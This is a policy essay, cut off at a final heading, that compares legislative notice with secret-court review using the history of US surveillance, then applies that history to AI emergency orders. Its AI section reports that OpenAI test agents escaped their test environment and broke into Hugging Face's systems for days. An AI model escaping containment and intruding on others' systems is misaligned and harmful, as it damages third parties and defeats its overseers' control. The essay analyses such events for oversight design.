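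The letter also mentioned Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. That project was public, and Congress cut off most of its funding two months later. The two programs differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that legislators could use their power over spending only when they could discuss the program.

The surveillance court knew even less. The government told its presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the program in January 2002 and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that May, but did not tell the other judges until 2006. Like the legislators, Lamberth and Kollar-Kotelly in effect received only notice. The government did not ask them to approve the program, so they could not rule on it. They could only protect the court's own work by having the Justice Department screen ordinary applications for information that came from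 the program.

#### Who forced the changes

The first serious challenge came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith and James Comey, two senior Justice Department lawyers, concluded that part of the program had no legal basis. The White House called the Gang of Eight to a meeting on March 10. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the legislators had agreed the program should continue, but several of them denied it. Nobody had voted or signed anything, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Bush renewed the program without the department's approval, then changed it after Comey and the FBI director prepared to resign. The bulk collection of internet records stopped until July, when Kollar-Kotelly approved it under FISA.

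The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interceptions on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Lawsuits and hearings followed. In January 2007 Gonzales, by then attorney general, announced that a surveillance court judge had approved the interceptions and that the president would stop authorizing them himself.

The judge's orders let NSA officials decide whether there was probable cause to monitor a particular foreign phone number or email address. When the government asked for a renewal in April, a different judge, Roger Vinson, refused to let this continue because FISA gave the decision to the court. Less than three months after the court took over, a judge had refused something that the informed legislators had been unable to stop in five years. The refusal had effect only until August, when the Protect America Act removed the need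 for a separate order on each target abroad.

The Inspectors General (2009) of five agencies later reviewed the whole program on Congress's orders. They found that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its value was unclear, according to a *New York Times* report included in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office. They interviewed more than 200 people, but Democracy Now!'s *Gov’t Report* (2009) named several former officials who refused to talk, including Attorney General John Ashcroft, CIA director George Tenet and John Yoo, who had written the early legal opinions. Congress could demand an explanation, but it fully used that power only after the program had ended, and even then it didn't hear from some of the people who knew most.

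### The bulk collection of phone records

The court began supervising the collection of phone records before it began supervising the interceptions. In May 2006 a judge ordered phone companies to send the NSA daily records of Americans' calls, including the numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that later sued over the program, said it covered all the major phone companies.

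The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the court order a business to hand over records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The judge did not write an opinion explaining how everybody's calls could be relevant. No phone company challenged the order at the time, and the court heard only from the government.

#### The rule the NSA broke

The court allowed the NSA to search the records only for phone numbers that the agency had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been breaking this rule from the beginning. Every day, NSA computers compared the new records with an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers. Only 1,935 of them, about 11%, met the court's standard, although the agency had told the judges that all of them did.

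Reggie Walton, the judge handling the case, wrote that the safeguard had never worked effectively. The episode shows that a judge can discover little alone but can do a lot after learning the truth. The court had renewed the program for almost three years on a false description. Within weeks of the correction, Walton required the NSA to ask the court before it searched for any number, unless somebody's life was in immediate danger. He let the collection continue, and the requirement lasted about six months.

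#### What Congress did with what it knew

The intelligence committees knew about the program and received the court's main rulings. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified paper for all members to read in a secure room. In 2011 the House committee didn't forward the invitation to read it to the rest of the House. As a result, many representatives voted without having had a chance to read the paper.

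Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, had anticipated this problem. His office's *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* (2008) argued that Congress could not judge the surveillance laws without understanding how the court interpreted them. In 2011 he and Senator Mark Udall warned the Senate that Americans would be angry to learn how the government was reading the Patriot Act, but they could not say what that reading was. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting it.

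Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks did so. The surveillance court then published its first full explanation of why the program was lawful. In the ACLU's *FISA Court Releases Opinion Justifying NSA Call Records Program*, the group's lawyer Jameel Jaffer dismissed the opinion as an attempt to justify "a secret decision that was made seven years ago". Jaffer was about to argue against the government in another court, but he was right about the timing. More than a dozen judges had renewed the program by then.

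#### A public case with two sides

The leak also made it possible to sue. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702. The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping* recounts the government's argument that the plaintiffs, including the magazine, had no standing because they could not show that the NSA had collected their communications. The ACLU could show that its phone records had been collected, because the order Snowden leaked was addressed to its phone company.

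In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU. It held that Congress's permission to collect "relevant" records did not cover records of everyone's calls. It did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution.

The government had argued that Congress approved the program when it renewed Section 215 after receiving notice. The appeals court rejected this argument too, partly because so few members had known what they were renewing. As the argument shows, the government may later cite the silence of legislators who were told about a program as consent, even if they couldn't stop it. Supporters of secret notice tend to overlook this danger.

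Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act that June, with a six-month transition. When the government asked to keep collecting during the transition, a surveillance court judge granted the request and openly disagreed with the New York court's ruling. He may have been right about the law. But the judges who had heard both sides reached a different answer from those who had heard only one, which is a reason to trust the earlier approvals less.

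None of these judges had to decide whether the program was useful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, examined that question in 2014. It found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

Section 702 should have been the easiest of these programs to check. Congress passed it openly in 2008, the court reviewed its rules every year, and the committees received regular reports. The government chose 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target emails an American, the NSA also collects the American's side of the conversation. The FBI can then search part of the collection for that American's name or address without a warrant.

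The court has repeatedly found serious problems. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned from a late government disclosure that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that part of the program violated the Fourth Amendment. The NSA tightened its rules, and Bates approved them the next month. Mother Jones' *Court Slams NSA for “Third Instance in Less Than Three Years”* (2013) highlights a footnote in which Bates complained about the government's third substantial misstatement to the court in less than three years, one of which concerned the phone records.

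The court struggled for longer with the FBI's searches. In 2018 it refused to approve the bureau's search rules until the FBI agreed to record its reasons for looking up Americans. But FBI employees still made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for protesters, members of Congress, journalists, crime victims and donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

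Most of this became known because Justice Department lawyers audited the searches and reported the results to the court. The judges demanded corrections, praised signs of improvement and renewed the program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accused the court of giving the FBI "all-but-endless do-overs" during seven years of violations (EFF, 2023).

The later figures support the judges' approach more than EFF allowed. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. It had changed its search system so that employees no longer searched the Section 702 data by default, and supervisors had to approve more searches. Congress then put the approval rules into the 2024 law, which contained more than 50 reforms by the count of the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026). Judges, auditors and legislators all contributed to the fall, but the public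 record doesn't show how much each did.

The figures may also be incomplete. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702 at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that one FBI tool had been running uncounted searches. The tool let agents pick out people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI switched it off and later brought back a rebuilt version, according to VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by WIRED. The official count for 2025 was 7,413, about a third more than the year before, though the intelligence director's office described the increase as slight.

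#### Does the FBI need a warrant?

Supporters of the program argue that the FBI should not need a judge's permission for each search because the government has already obtained the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares reading them to looking up a tax return the government already holds. It adds that the surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

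Taxpayers know that they are sending the government a return, which weakens the comparison. A federal judge in Brooklyn also disagreed with the surveillance court, in a criminal case where the defendant had a lawyer. In a ruling made public in January 2025, she held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for the defendant's messages, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence. As with the phone records, the government did worse before a judge who heard from the other side.

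### The opinion the government withheld

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved Section 702 for another year but criticized the filters that analysts use to pull Americans' messages from the data. The opinion is still secret. According to VPNLab's summary of press reports, the court found that using these filters counts as searching for Americans, so analysts need the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for any other search. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, and the Justice Department appealed part of the ruling.

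The department gave the opinion to Congress in April, while the Senate was debating whether to renew Section 702. The Intercept (2026) reported that the program's supporters needed more time, and that Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension in return for a letter from Cotton and Warner asking for the opinion to be released within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, presented the letter as a commitment to declassify the opinion, but the senators could commit only to asking for its release.

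The opinion was not released by May 15. On June 3 Wyden (2026) wrote to all his colleagues that it described "serious abuses". He put the details in a separate classified letter, which senators and staff with clearances could read in a secure office. He also complained that FBI searches in a category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025 without explanation. Wyden is the program's most persistent critic in the Senate, and people without a clearance cannot check his description against the opinion.

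The law allows 180 days to review and release important opinions, and that deadline passed on September 13. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the responsibility lay with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised in writing in July to meet the deadline. In October Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argued that the administration was breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The record does not establish why the administration missed the deadline. Officials may have been protecting intelligence methods, though they could have published a version that left those out.

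#### A law that ended and a program that didn't

Congress had meanwhile let Section 702 lapse on June 12. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) traced the final breakdown to the president's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats who might have voted for an extension refused to give the power to Pulte, a housing official whom Wyden accused of leading bogus fraud investigations of the president's critics. Their refusal was a political judgment, which no judge could have made, about who could be trusted with the program.

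The collection continued anyway because the law's transition rules keep any existing order in force until it expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies must still hand over messages, and the surveillance court can still hear their objections or punish them for refusing. The court's approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. It could not realistically apply for orders on all of its almost 350,000 targets, since the court handled only a few hundred applications in 2025.

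Six days before the lapse, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance. Such an order could, depending on what it covered, return the country to something like the arrangement of 2001, in which the president alone approved surveillance. Notice to Congress would probably not have prevented the order, since two committee chairs had suggested it.

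In November the intelligence director, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before newly elected members took their seats in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, supported acting early because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden wanted a warrant requirement and said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of December 4, Congress had not renewed Section 702, and the government had not published the March opinion.

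### Notice alone: the Iran arms sales

In August 1985 President Ronald Reagan's administration allowed Israel to sell American missiles to Iran, hoping that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. The CIA helped move another shipment in November, although Reagan had not signed a finding. The agency's deputy director objected when he found out, and on December 5 Reagan tried to approve the operation retroactively by signing a finding. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed the finding.

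Reagan signed a new finding on January 17, 1986, instructing the CIA director not to tell Congress until the president decided otherwise. The law at the time required late notice to come "in a timely fashion". Congress heard nothing for almost ten months, until a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales in November. The Justice Department defended the delay in an opinion the next month, concluding that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice.

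By then officials had also found a way around Congress's strongest power, its control of spending. In 1984 Congress had barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to help the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Oliver North, a White House staff member, instead sent the rebels some of the profits from the arms sales to Iran, which Congress could not withhold because it had not provided the money.

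The exposure led to a long public investigation and several convictions. Appeals courts overturned North's and Poindexter's convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992. Congress responded by requiring written findings and banning retroactive ones. Some members had also wanted to replace "timely" notice with a deadline in days, but Congress did not make that change.

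Early notice might well have stopped the sales, because the secretaries of state and defense both opposed them and at least some of the legislators would probably have agreed with them. A judge would have helped less with the main question, whether selling missiles for hostages would free the captives or encourage more kidnappings. But a judge could have seen that the CIA had acted in November without a finding.

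### The case for notice

In the two programs that began in 2001, some legislators knew before any judge did. They also knew years before the public.

| Program | Legislators first told | A judge first told | First ruling by the surveillance court | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran arms sales, from August 1985 | November 1986 | No judge told | None | November 1986 |
| Warrantless interceptions, from October 2001 | October 2001 | January 2002 | January 2007 | December 2005 |
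| Bulk phone records, from October 2001 | October 2001 | January 2002 | May 2006 | June 2013, though *USA Today* had reported them in May 2006 |

Supporters of notice can argue that legislators are better placed than judges to decide whether a secret program is wise. Legislators answer to voters, control the agencies' funding, and can compare the program with the agencies' other work. A judge usually sees one request at a time and must approve it if it meets the legal test, even if the program is useless.

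The best example is the NSA's bulk collection of internet records, a program that few people remember. The court approved it in 2004 and allowed it again in 2010 after serious violations. In 2011 Senators Wyden and Udall spent months asking officials to show that the program worked. The senators said the officials couldn't, and the program ended that year, while it was still secret. The NSA gave its own operational reasons for stopping, so the senators may have claimed too much credit. Still, they were asking whether the program was worth having, which the judges had no power to decide.

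Elsewhere, secrecy took away most of the legislators' advantages. Rockefeller had no expert to consult. Wyden could not explain to voters, or even to most other senators in open debate, why they should care. Critics of the warrantless program could have cut off its money only by persuading hundreds of colleagues who didn't know it existed. Congress acted decisively in 2015 and 2026, after the programs had become public.

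The power over money is also slow. It matters for a program that needs funds every year, but it would matter much less for a cyber operation that takes ten minutes, or for an order suspending an AI model, which costs the government almost nothing.

### The case for the court

The surveillance court's main advantage is that officials need its permission. Judges Vinson, Walton and Bates used that power in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and each time the government had to change what it was doing. They did not have to persuade a majority of Congress or wait for a newspaper to report on the programs. But when Rockefeller objected in a letter to Cheney, Cheney could ignore it.

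But the judges used their power to correct programs, not to end them. Bates approved new rules within weeks, and the 2026 opinion reportedly combined sharp criticism with permission to continue for another year. Correction may be the right approach when the problem is a faulty filter, but it works badly when the whole program rests on a misreading of the law, as the New York appeals court found the phone records program did. In that case the surveillance court did more harm than a powerless committee could have, because the companies and agencies could rely on its orders for more than nine years.

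The court's repeated reviews were more valuable than its first approvals. Officials needed a judge to renew the phone records program about every 90 days and Section 702 surveillance every year, so they had to keep explaining themselves to someone who could refuse. Judges still learned of most violations from the government's own reports, but officials had a reason to report them because the next renewal depended on the court's trust. The covert action law has no similar point at which an operation stops unless legislators agree to continue it.

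When the judges explained their decisions in writing, as Walton and Bates did, later judges, legislators and eventually the public could see what had gone wrong. The May 2006 order gave no reasons, so there was no reasoning to dispute. But even a thorough opinion does little for public debate if the executive branch can keep it secret, and the March 2026 ruling has still not been published.

Legislators have a way around that obstacle. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. As of early December the Senate had not voted to publish the March opinion.

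## Three AI emergencies worked through under each check

The secret surveillance programs ran for years, so judges and legislators who learned about them late could still change them. But an AI emergency might be over in days. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how long each stage of an emergency takes and how much waiting for a judge would matter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

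OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities when AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a technical report with the main dates, and Hugging Face gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems; staff decide not to stop the test |
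| July 8 | The activity that leads to the break-in begins |
| July 11 to 13 | The agents are inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face ends the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and its report to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
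| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all work with the main model involved |

Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted on the link page skybrian-links, covers about 108 hours of the agents' activity, from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13 (UTC). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it what had happened. Reuters dated the companies' first contact to about July 20. OpenAI's report mentions an earlier contact on July 17, but OpenAI was then asking as an ordinary customer whether its own data was safe.

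Identifying the source of the attack took longer than a judge's decision would have taken, even at the surveillance court's usual pace of a week. According to the published dates, nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI before July 20, so nobody could have asked for an order against the company until then. That was 12 days after the activity began and a week after the intrusion ended. If officials had applied on July 20, a judge with a 24-hour deadline would have ruled by July 21, four days before OpenAI finished stopping the main model.

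The answer changes if officials know the source from the start. If they had traced the attack to OpenAI on July 11, a judge with a 24-hour deadline would have ruled while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems, but one who took a week would have ruled several days after the attack ended.

Earlier reporting would have saved more time than a faster court. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June 27 alert came 11 days before the activity that led to the break-in, which is long enough for an ordinary application to a judge. Neither of the main House bills would clearly have required OpenAI to report that alert. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report a qualifying incident after becoming aware of it. Counting from July 20, the deadline would have been August 4. The July FRONTIER Act would allow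 72 hours, so the report would have been due by July 23, two days after OpenAI made the incident public.

### Four designs on the same clock

This section works through each of the three example cases under four designs. The hours are assumptions, and hour 0 is when officials conclude that they need to act.

- With notice afterwards, officials act at hour 0 and tell the relevant members of Congress by hour 72. No court reviews the action.
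- With prior approval, officials spend eight hours writing a short sworn application. A judge rules four hours later, at hour 12.
- With ratification, officials act at hour 0. A judge makes a first decision by hour 24 and a fuller one, after a hearing, by hour 96.
- With ratification plus notice, officials follow the same schedule but also tell selected legislators about the action, and about the judge's first decision, by hour 24.

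Twelve hours is longer than Judge Lamberth's phone approvals took on September 11 but shorter than the week the surveillance court ordinarily takes. That is enough time to write down the evidence but not to repeat any long tests.

#### Case A: the order to suspend a model

| Design | Timeline | Who can stop it | What they see | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice afterwards | Suspension at hour 0; Congress hears by hour 72 | Nobody outside the executive branch | Legislators see the order and the officials' reasons | Officials can restore the model, but customers keep their losses |
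| Prior approval | Ruling at hour 12, then suspension | The judge, before it starts | A short sworn statement, and perhaps the company's answer | After a refusal, there is nothing to undo |
| Ratification | Suspension at hour 0; rulings at hours 24 and 96 | The judge, after up to a day | At hour 24, the sworn statement and the company's answer; at hour 96, test results and evidence from customers | The judge can restore the model after a day's losses |
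| Ratification plus notice | The same, with legislators told by hour 24 | The judge; legislators can only object | The judge sees the same evidence; legislators see the order and the ruling | The same |

Ratification suits this case best. If officials are right about the hospital attack, the model is offline before criminals can use it. If they are wrong, the company gets it back the next day. Prior approval would spare the company that day, but criminals would have the model for another 12 hours.

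The judge could do more than approve or refuse. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order could be limited to particular users or uses. It would have to state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. A judge at hour 24 could therefore ask whether the company had already made the correction. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions other partial measures for regulators to consider, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

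If legislators also receive notice, they can ask whether stopping the attack was worth the disruption to clinics. They are unlikely to change the outcome in the first four days, but they could amend the law before the next emergency.

#### Case B: the secret search

Suppose the search takes six hours.

| Design | Timeline | Who can stop it | What they see | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
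| Notice afterwards | Search from hour 0 to hour 6; Congress hears by hour 72 | Nobody outside the executive branch | Legislators see the officials' summary | Officials can delete the files but not forget what they read |
| Prior approval | Ruling at hour 12; search from hour 12 to hour 18 | The judge, before it starts | Sworn facts about the suspect and the files, with a technical adviser's opinion | After a refusal, there is nothing to undo |
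| Ratification | Search from hour 0 to hour 6; ruling at hour 24 | Nobody in time to prevent it | The same facts, and perhaps what the search found | The judge can order officials to delete the files and not use them |
| Ratification plus notice | The same, with legislators told by hour 24 | Nobody in time to prevent it | The same; legislators also learn how the judge ruled | The same, and legislators can ask whether officials really deleted the files |

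Here prior approval is clearly better. The suspect doesn't know that officials are coming, so a 12-hour wait usually does little harm, and officials probably need that long to plan the search. A search without a judge's approval would also often violate the Fourth Amendment. And a judge who rules at hour 24 may already know what officials found, which makes it harder to decide fairly whether they had good reason to look.

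The exception is when an employee is deleting files at that moment. Officials could then copy the files at once but keep the copy sealed until the judge ruled. If the judge refused, they would delete the copy unread. Because thieves could steal even a sealed copy, officials should copy only the records they think are in danger.

#### Case C: the cyber operation abroad

| Design | Timeline | Who can stop it | What they see | What they can undo |
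|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice afterwards | The operation takes ten minutes at hour 0; the Gang of Eight hears by hour 72 | Nobody outside the executive branch | The eight see the president's finding and a briefing | Nobody can undo the damage or the retaliation |
| Prior approval | Ruling at hour 12, then the operation | The judge, but only on whether the system is preparing attacks | Intelligence reports, with nobody speaking for the operators | After a refusal, there is nothing to undo, but the attack on the power companies may go ahead |
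| Ratification | Operation at hour 0; ruling at hour 24 | Nobody in time | The same reports, and the results | The judge can only end any access that continues |
| Ratification plus notice | The same, with the Gang of Eight told by hour 24 | Nobody in time | The judge and the eight see much the same material | The same |

Ratification comes too late to affect this operation. Officials are likely to spend days or weeks preparing to enter a foreign data center. They could brief the Gang of Eight during that time, which is already the default under the covert action law, and the legislators could warn the president about retaliation while the president could still call off the operation. Prior notice is better in this case than notice afterwards, so an emergency law should not replace it with a 72-hour deadline that officials would come to treat as normal.

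The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that a judge could usefully ask officials how they know they have found the right system. On July 16 the victim had studied the attack closely but still didn't know whose model was behind it. The model belonged to an American company, so an official who blamed a foreign laboratory that week and disabled its computers would have hit the wrong target. If officials went to the judge while preparing the operation, the question need not delay it.

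### When is prior approval worth the delay?

The cases differ mainly in how much harm a wrongful action does and how much harm may occur while officials wait. A simple rule combines the two. Prior approval is worth its delay when

*p* × *L* > *d* × *h*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrongful and the judge stops it, *L* is the harm avoided by stopping it, *d* is the delay in hours, and *h* is the expected harm from each hour of delay.

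The table applies the rule to an order suspending a model. All the numbers are invented. A wrongful suspension costs customers $10 million a day for 20 days, and the attack that officials fear would cost $500 million.

| | Slow danger | Fast danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge stops a wrongful order (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
| Harm this avoids (*L*) | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Expected benefit of asking first** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |
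| Delay (*d*) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Chance of an attack in each hour of waiting | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected harm per hour (*h*) | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$6 million** | **$120 million** |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 40 hours | 2 hours |

Officials should ask a judge first in the case of the slow danger. With the fast one, they should act first unless a judge can rule within two hours. The two columns differ only in the hourly chance of an attack, which is the number officials are least likely to know. Officials who want to act immediately also have a reason to overestimate it.

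The rule compares prior approval with no judge at all. Ratification is a better alternative than having no judge, because the judge can still end a wrongful suspension after one day and spare customers the other 19. If the judge stops wrongful orders just as often as under prior approval, ratification avoids 10% of $190 million, or $19 million, with no cost from delay. Prior approval avoids $20 million but adds $6 million in delay costs, so its net benefit is $14 million, less than that of ratification even with the slow danger.

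That result depends on judges being about as willing to stop an action already under way as to refuse one beforehand. Suppose the chance that the judge stops a wrongful order falls from 10% to 5% once the model is offline. Ratification then avoids only $9.5 million, and prior approval is better. The two designs do equally well at about 7.4%. So in this example, Congress should choose ratification if judges would stop at least about three-quarters as many wrongful orders afterwards as beforehand. The surveillance court's public figures can't show whether its judges meet that standard.

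If officials order the company to delete the model instead of suspending it, a ruling the next day comes too late to save it, so prior approval is the better choice at any delay up to 40 hours.

The rule leaves out the judge's mistakes. If there were a 1% chance that the judge would wrongly refuse an order that would have prevented the $500 million attack, the expected cost of prior approval would rise by $5 million. The rule also measures every harm in money. A secret search may cost the company nothing and still seriously invade its employees' privacy, so Congress would have to put a dollar value on that harm before anyone could apply the rule.

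### Judges and advisers on call

Whichever design Congress chose, it would need people ready to run it. A standing panel of perhaps five judges, trained in advance and with access to classified information, would avoid a search for a suitable judge during an emergency. Bullock (2026) argues similarly in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government should start building regulators' technical expertise before it needs it, because this takes more than a few months. He criticizes the June action against Anthropic for relying on improvised legal powers and giving the company no due process.

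If the same small panel of five judges hears from the same officials in every case, the judges may come to trust those officials too readily. They may also forget what they learned if a year passes without an emergency. Choosing the judge by lot would help with the first problem, and regular exercises would help with the second. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that people also need to know in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown, who can order it, and whether the shutdown procedure works. An exercise could test the court and the company's off switch together.

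The judges would also need technical advisers, whom the court should choose and pay itself. Bullock warns that when AI companies pay their own safety auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the companies as little trouble as possible.

Even a good adviser can't do much in a day. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thought a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. After 24 hours, a judge could reasonably expect to learn which models were involved, what they did, and which safeguards were on. The judge would have to wait for a later hearing to learn why the models behaved that way and whether a repair would last.

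### Orders that lapse and can't be repeated

A short authorization that expires automatically puts the burden on officials, because the suspension ends if they do nothing. The June dispute had no such limit. The Commerce Department acted on June 12, and the controls kept Fable offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Under a 96-hour limit, the department would have had to persuade a judge by June 16 or let the model return.

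A time limit on an emergency order can fail in two ways. The order may end before the danger does, and a company that expects it to end soon has less reason to fix the problem. Or renewals may become routine, as they did when President Bush renewed the warrantless surveillance program every few weeks. Congress could make each renewal harder than the one before. For example, officials might need only a sworn statement for the first day, an independent test result for the first month, and a full hearing for anything longer.

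A ban on repeat orders stops officials from issuing a new order each time the old one expires. The FRONTIER Act's ban doesn't apply if the facts are "materially different", and officials could probably meet that exception by producing a new test result every few weeks. This would be harder if the judge who handled the first order also heard the second, and if officials had to list every earlier request about the same model.

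The company could also try to evade the ban by changing the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act normally extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models that the company trains largely on the original's outputs. That protects the public, but it could stop a company from building the safer replacement that would end the emergency. The company could apply to the secretary to lift part of the order, but the secretary would have 14 days to answer, while a judge in an emergency court could answer in one or two days.

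Officials who can't repeat an order might also use a different power. The clause that makes the FRONTIER Act the only route binds the federal government, not the states. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promoted a state power to halt dangerous AI releases, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If several states had such powers, a company could win before a federal judge and receive a state order the same afternoon. A state might have good reasons to issue one, but Congress should at least require any official who seeks a new order to disclose that a judge has already refused one.

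### Keeping the evidence and publishing it

Judges can review an order properly only if the evidence still exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model and the records of its activity as soon as practicable after receiving an order. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators used such records to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

The bill puts that duty only on the company. The officials' own evidence, including failed tests, messages from the competitor who gave the warning, and notes of any doubts, is just as important. Officials who realize they made a mistake have a motive to destroy those papers, as John Poindexter destroyed President Reagan's finding. Officials could send the court a sealed copy of their file at hour 0, before anyone knows whether the order was justified, which would make it difficult to alter the file later.

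Automatic disclosure would give officials a reason to be careful from the start. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog recounts how the Commerce Department acted through a secret letter in June. The public could read the letter four days later only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Anthropic had announced the order, but the company in Case B couldn't announce the search because it wouldn't know about it.

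A disclosure deadline is weak if the executive branch controls the release, as it does with the surveillance court's March opinion. The court itself could publish its ruling after 30 days unless a judge finds a specific reason to wait. For the operation abroad, even a short public notice might reveal who disabled the data center, so the automatic disclosure could go to the full intelligence committees first and to the public at a later set date.

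### Emergencies that become routine

An emergency power is easier to use than an ordinary one, so officials will be tempted to call more and more problems emergencies. The surge in emergency surveillance after September 11 may have been justified, but the total alone isn't enough to tell. The temptation may be greater with AI, because each improved model can appear dangerous.

Ratification lets officials act without waiting, which makes the emergency route more attractive than the ordinary one even when there is no hurry. A judge who sees one order at a time may not notice that officials are overusing it. Congress could limit how many times a year each official may act first, and require prior approval after that. A limit of three might be too low in a bad year, so a judge would need the power to allow an extra emergency action. Officials would also have to explain why they could not have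 applied earlier. If they had known about a weakness for two weeks, the judge could treat the case as an ordinary request, even if the danger was real.

Legislators are better placed than judges to notice overuse, because they can compare orders across judges and agencies. This is one of the stronger reasons for adding notice to ratification.

### Judges who defer to technical claims

A judge may approve a bad order because the evidence is too technical to question. If officials had told a judge in June that only a complete withdrawal of Fable would protect the public, the judge would have had little basis for disagreeing. Yet Anthropic later restored the model with a single additional filter aimed at one technique, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has shown that the filter was available on the first day, but a judge who asked about narrower measures might have shortened the shutdown.

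Judges sometimes rule against officials who cite national security. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 26, 2026. But Anthropic was in court to argue its side.

A standard list of questions would help, because a judge can ask them without technical training. The judge could check the supporting file for failed tests and independent repeats, and ask what evidence would change the officials' minds. The judge could also approve only the part of an order that the answers support. But officials would soon learn which answers satisfied the court, so an adviser would have to change the questions from time to time.

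The opposite danger is that the judge will sign whatever the technical adviser recommends. The adviser would then make the decision in practice, without life tenure or public accountability. To prevent this, a rule could require the judge to explain in a few plain sentences why the evidence was good enough. A judge who can't do that probably hasn't understood the case.

### Officials who ignore a refusal

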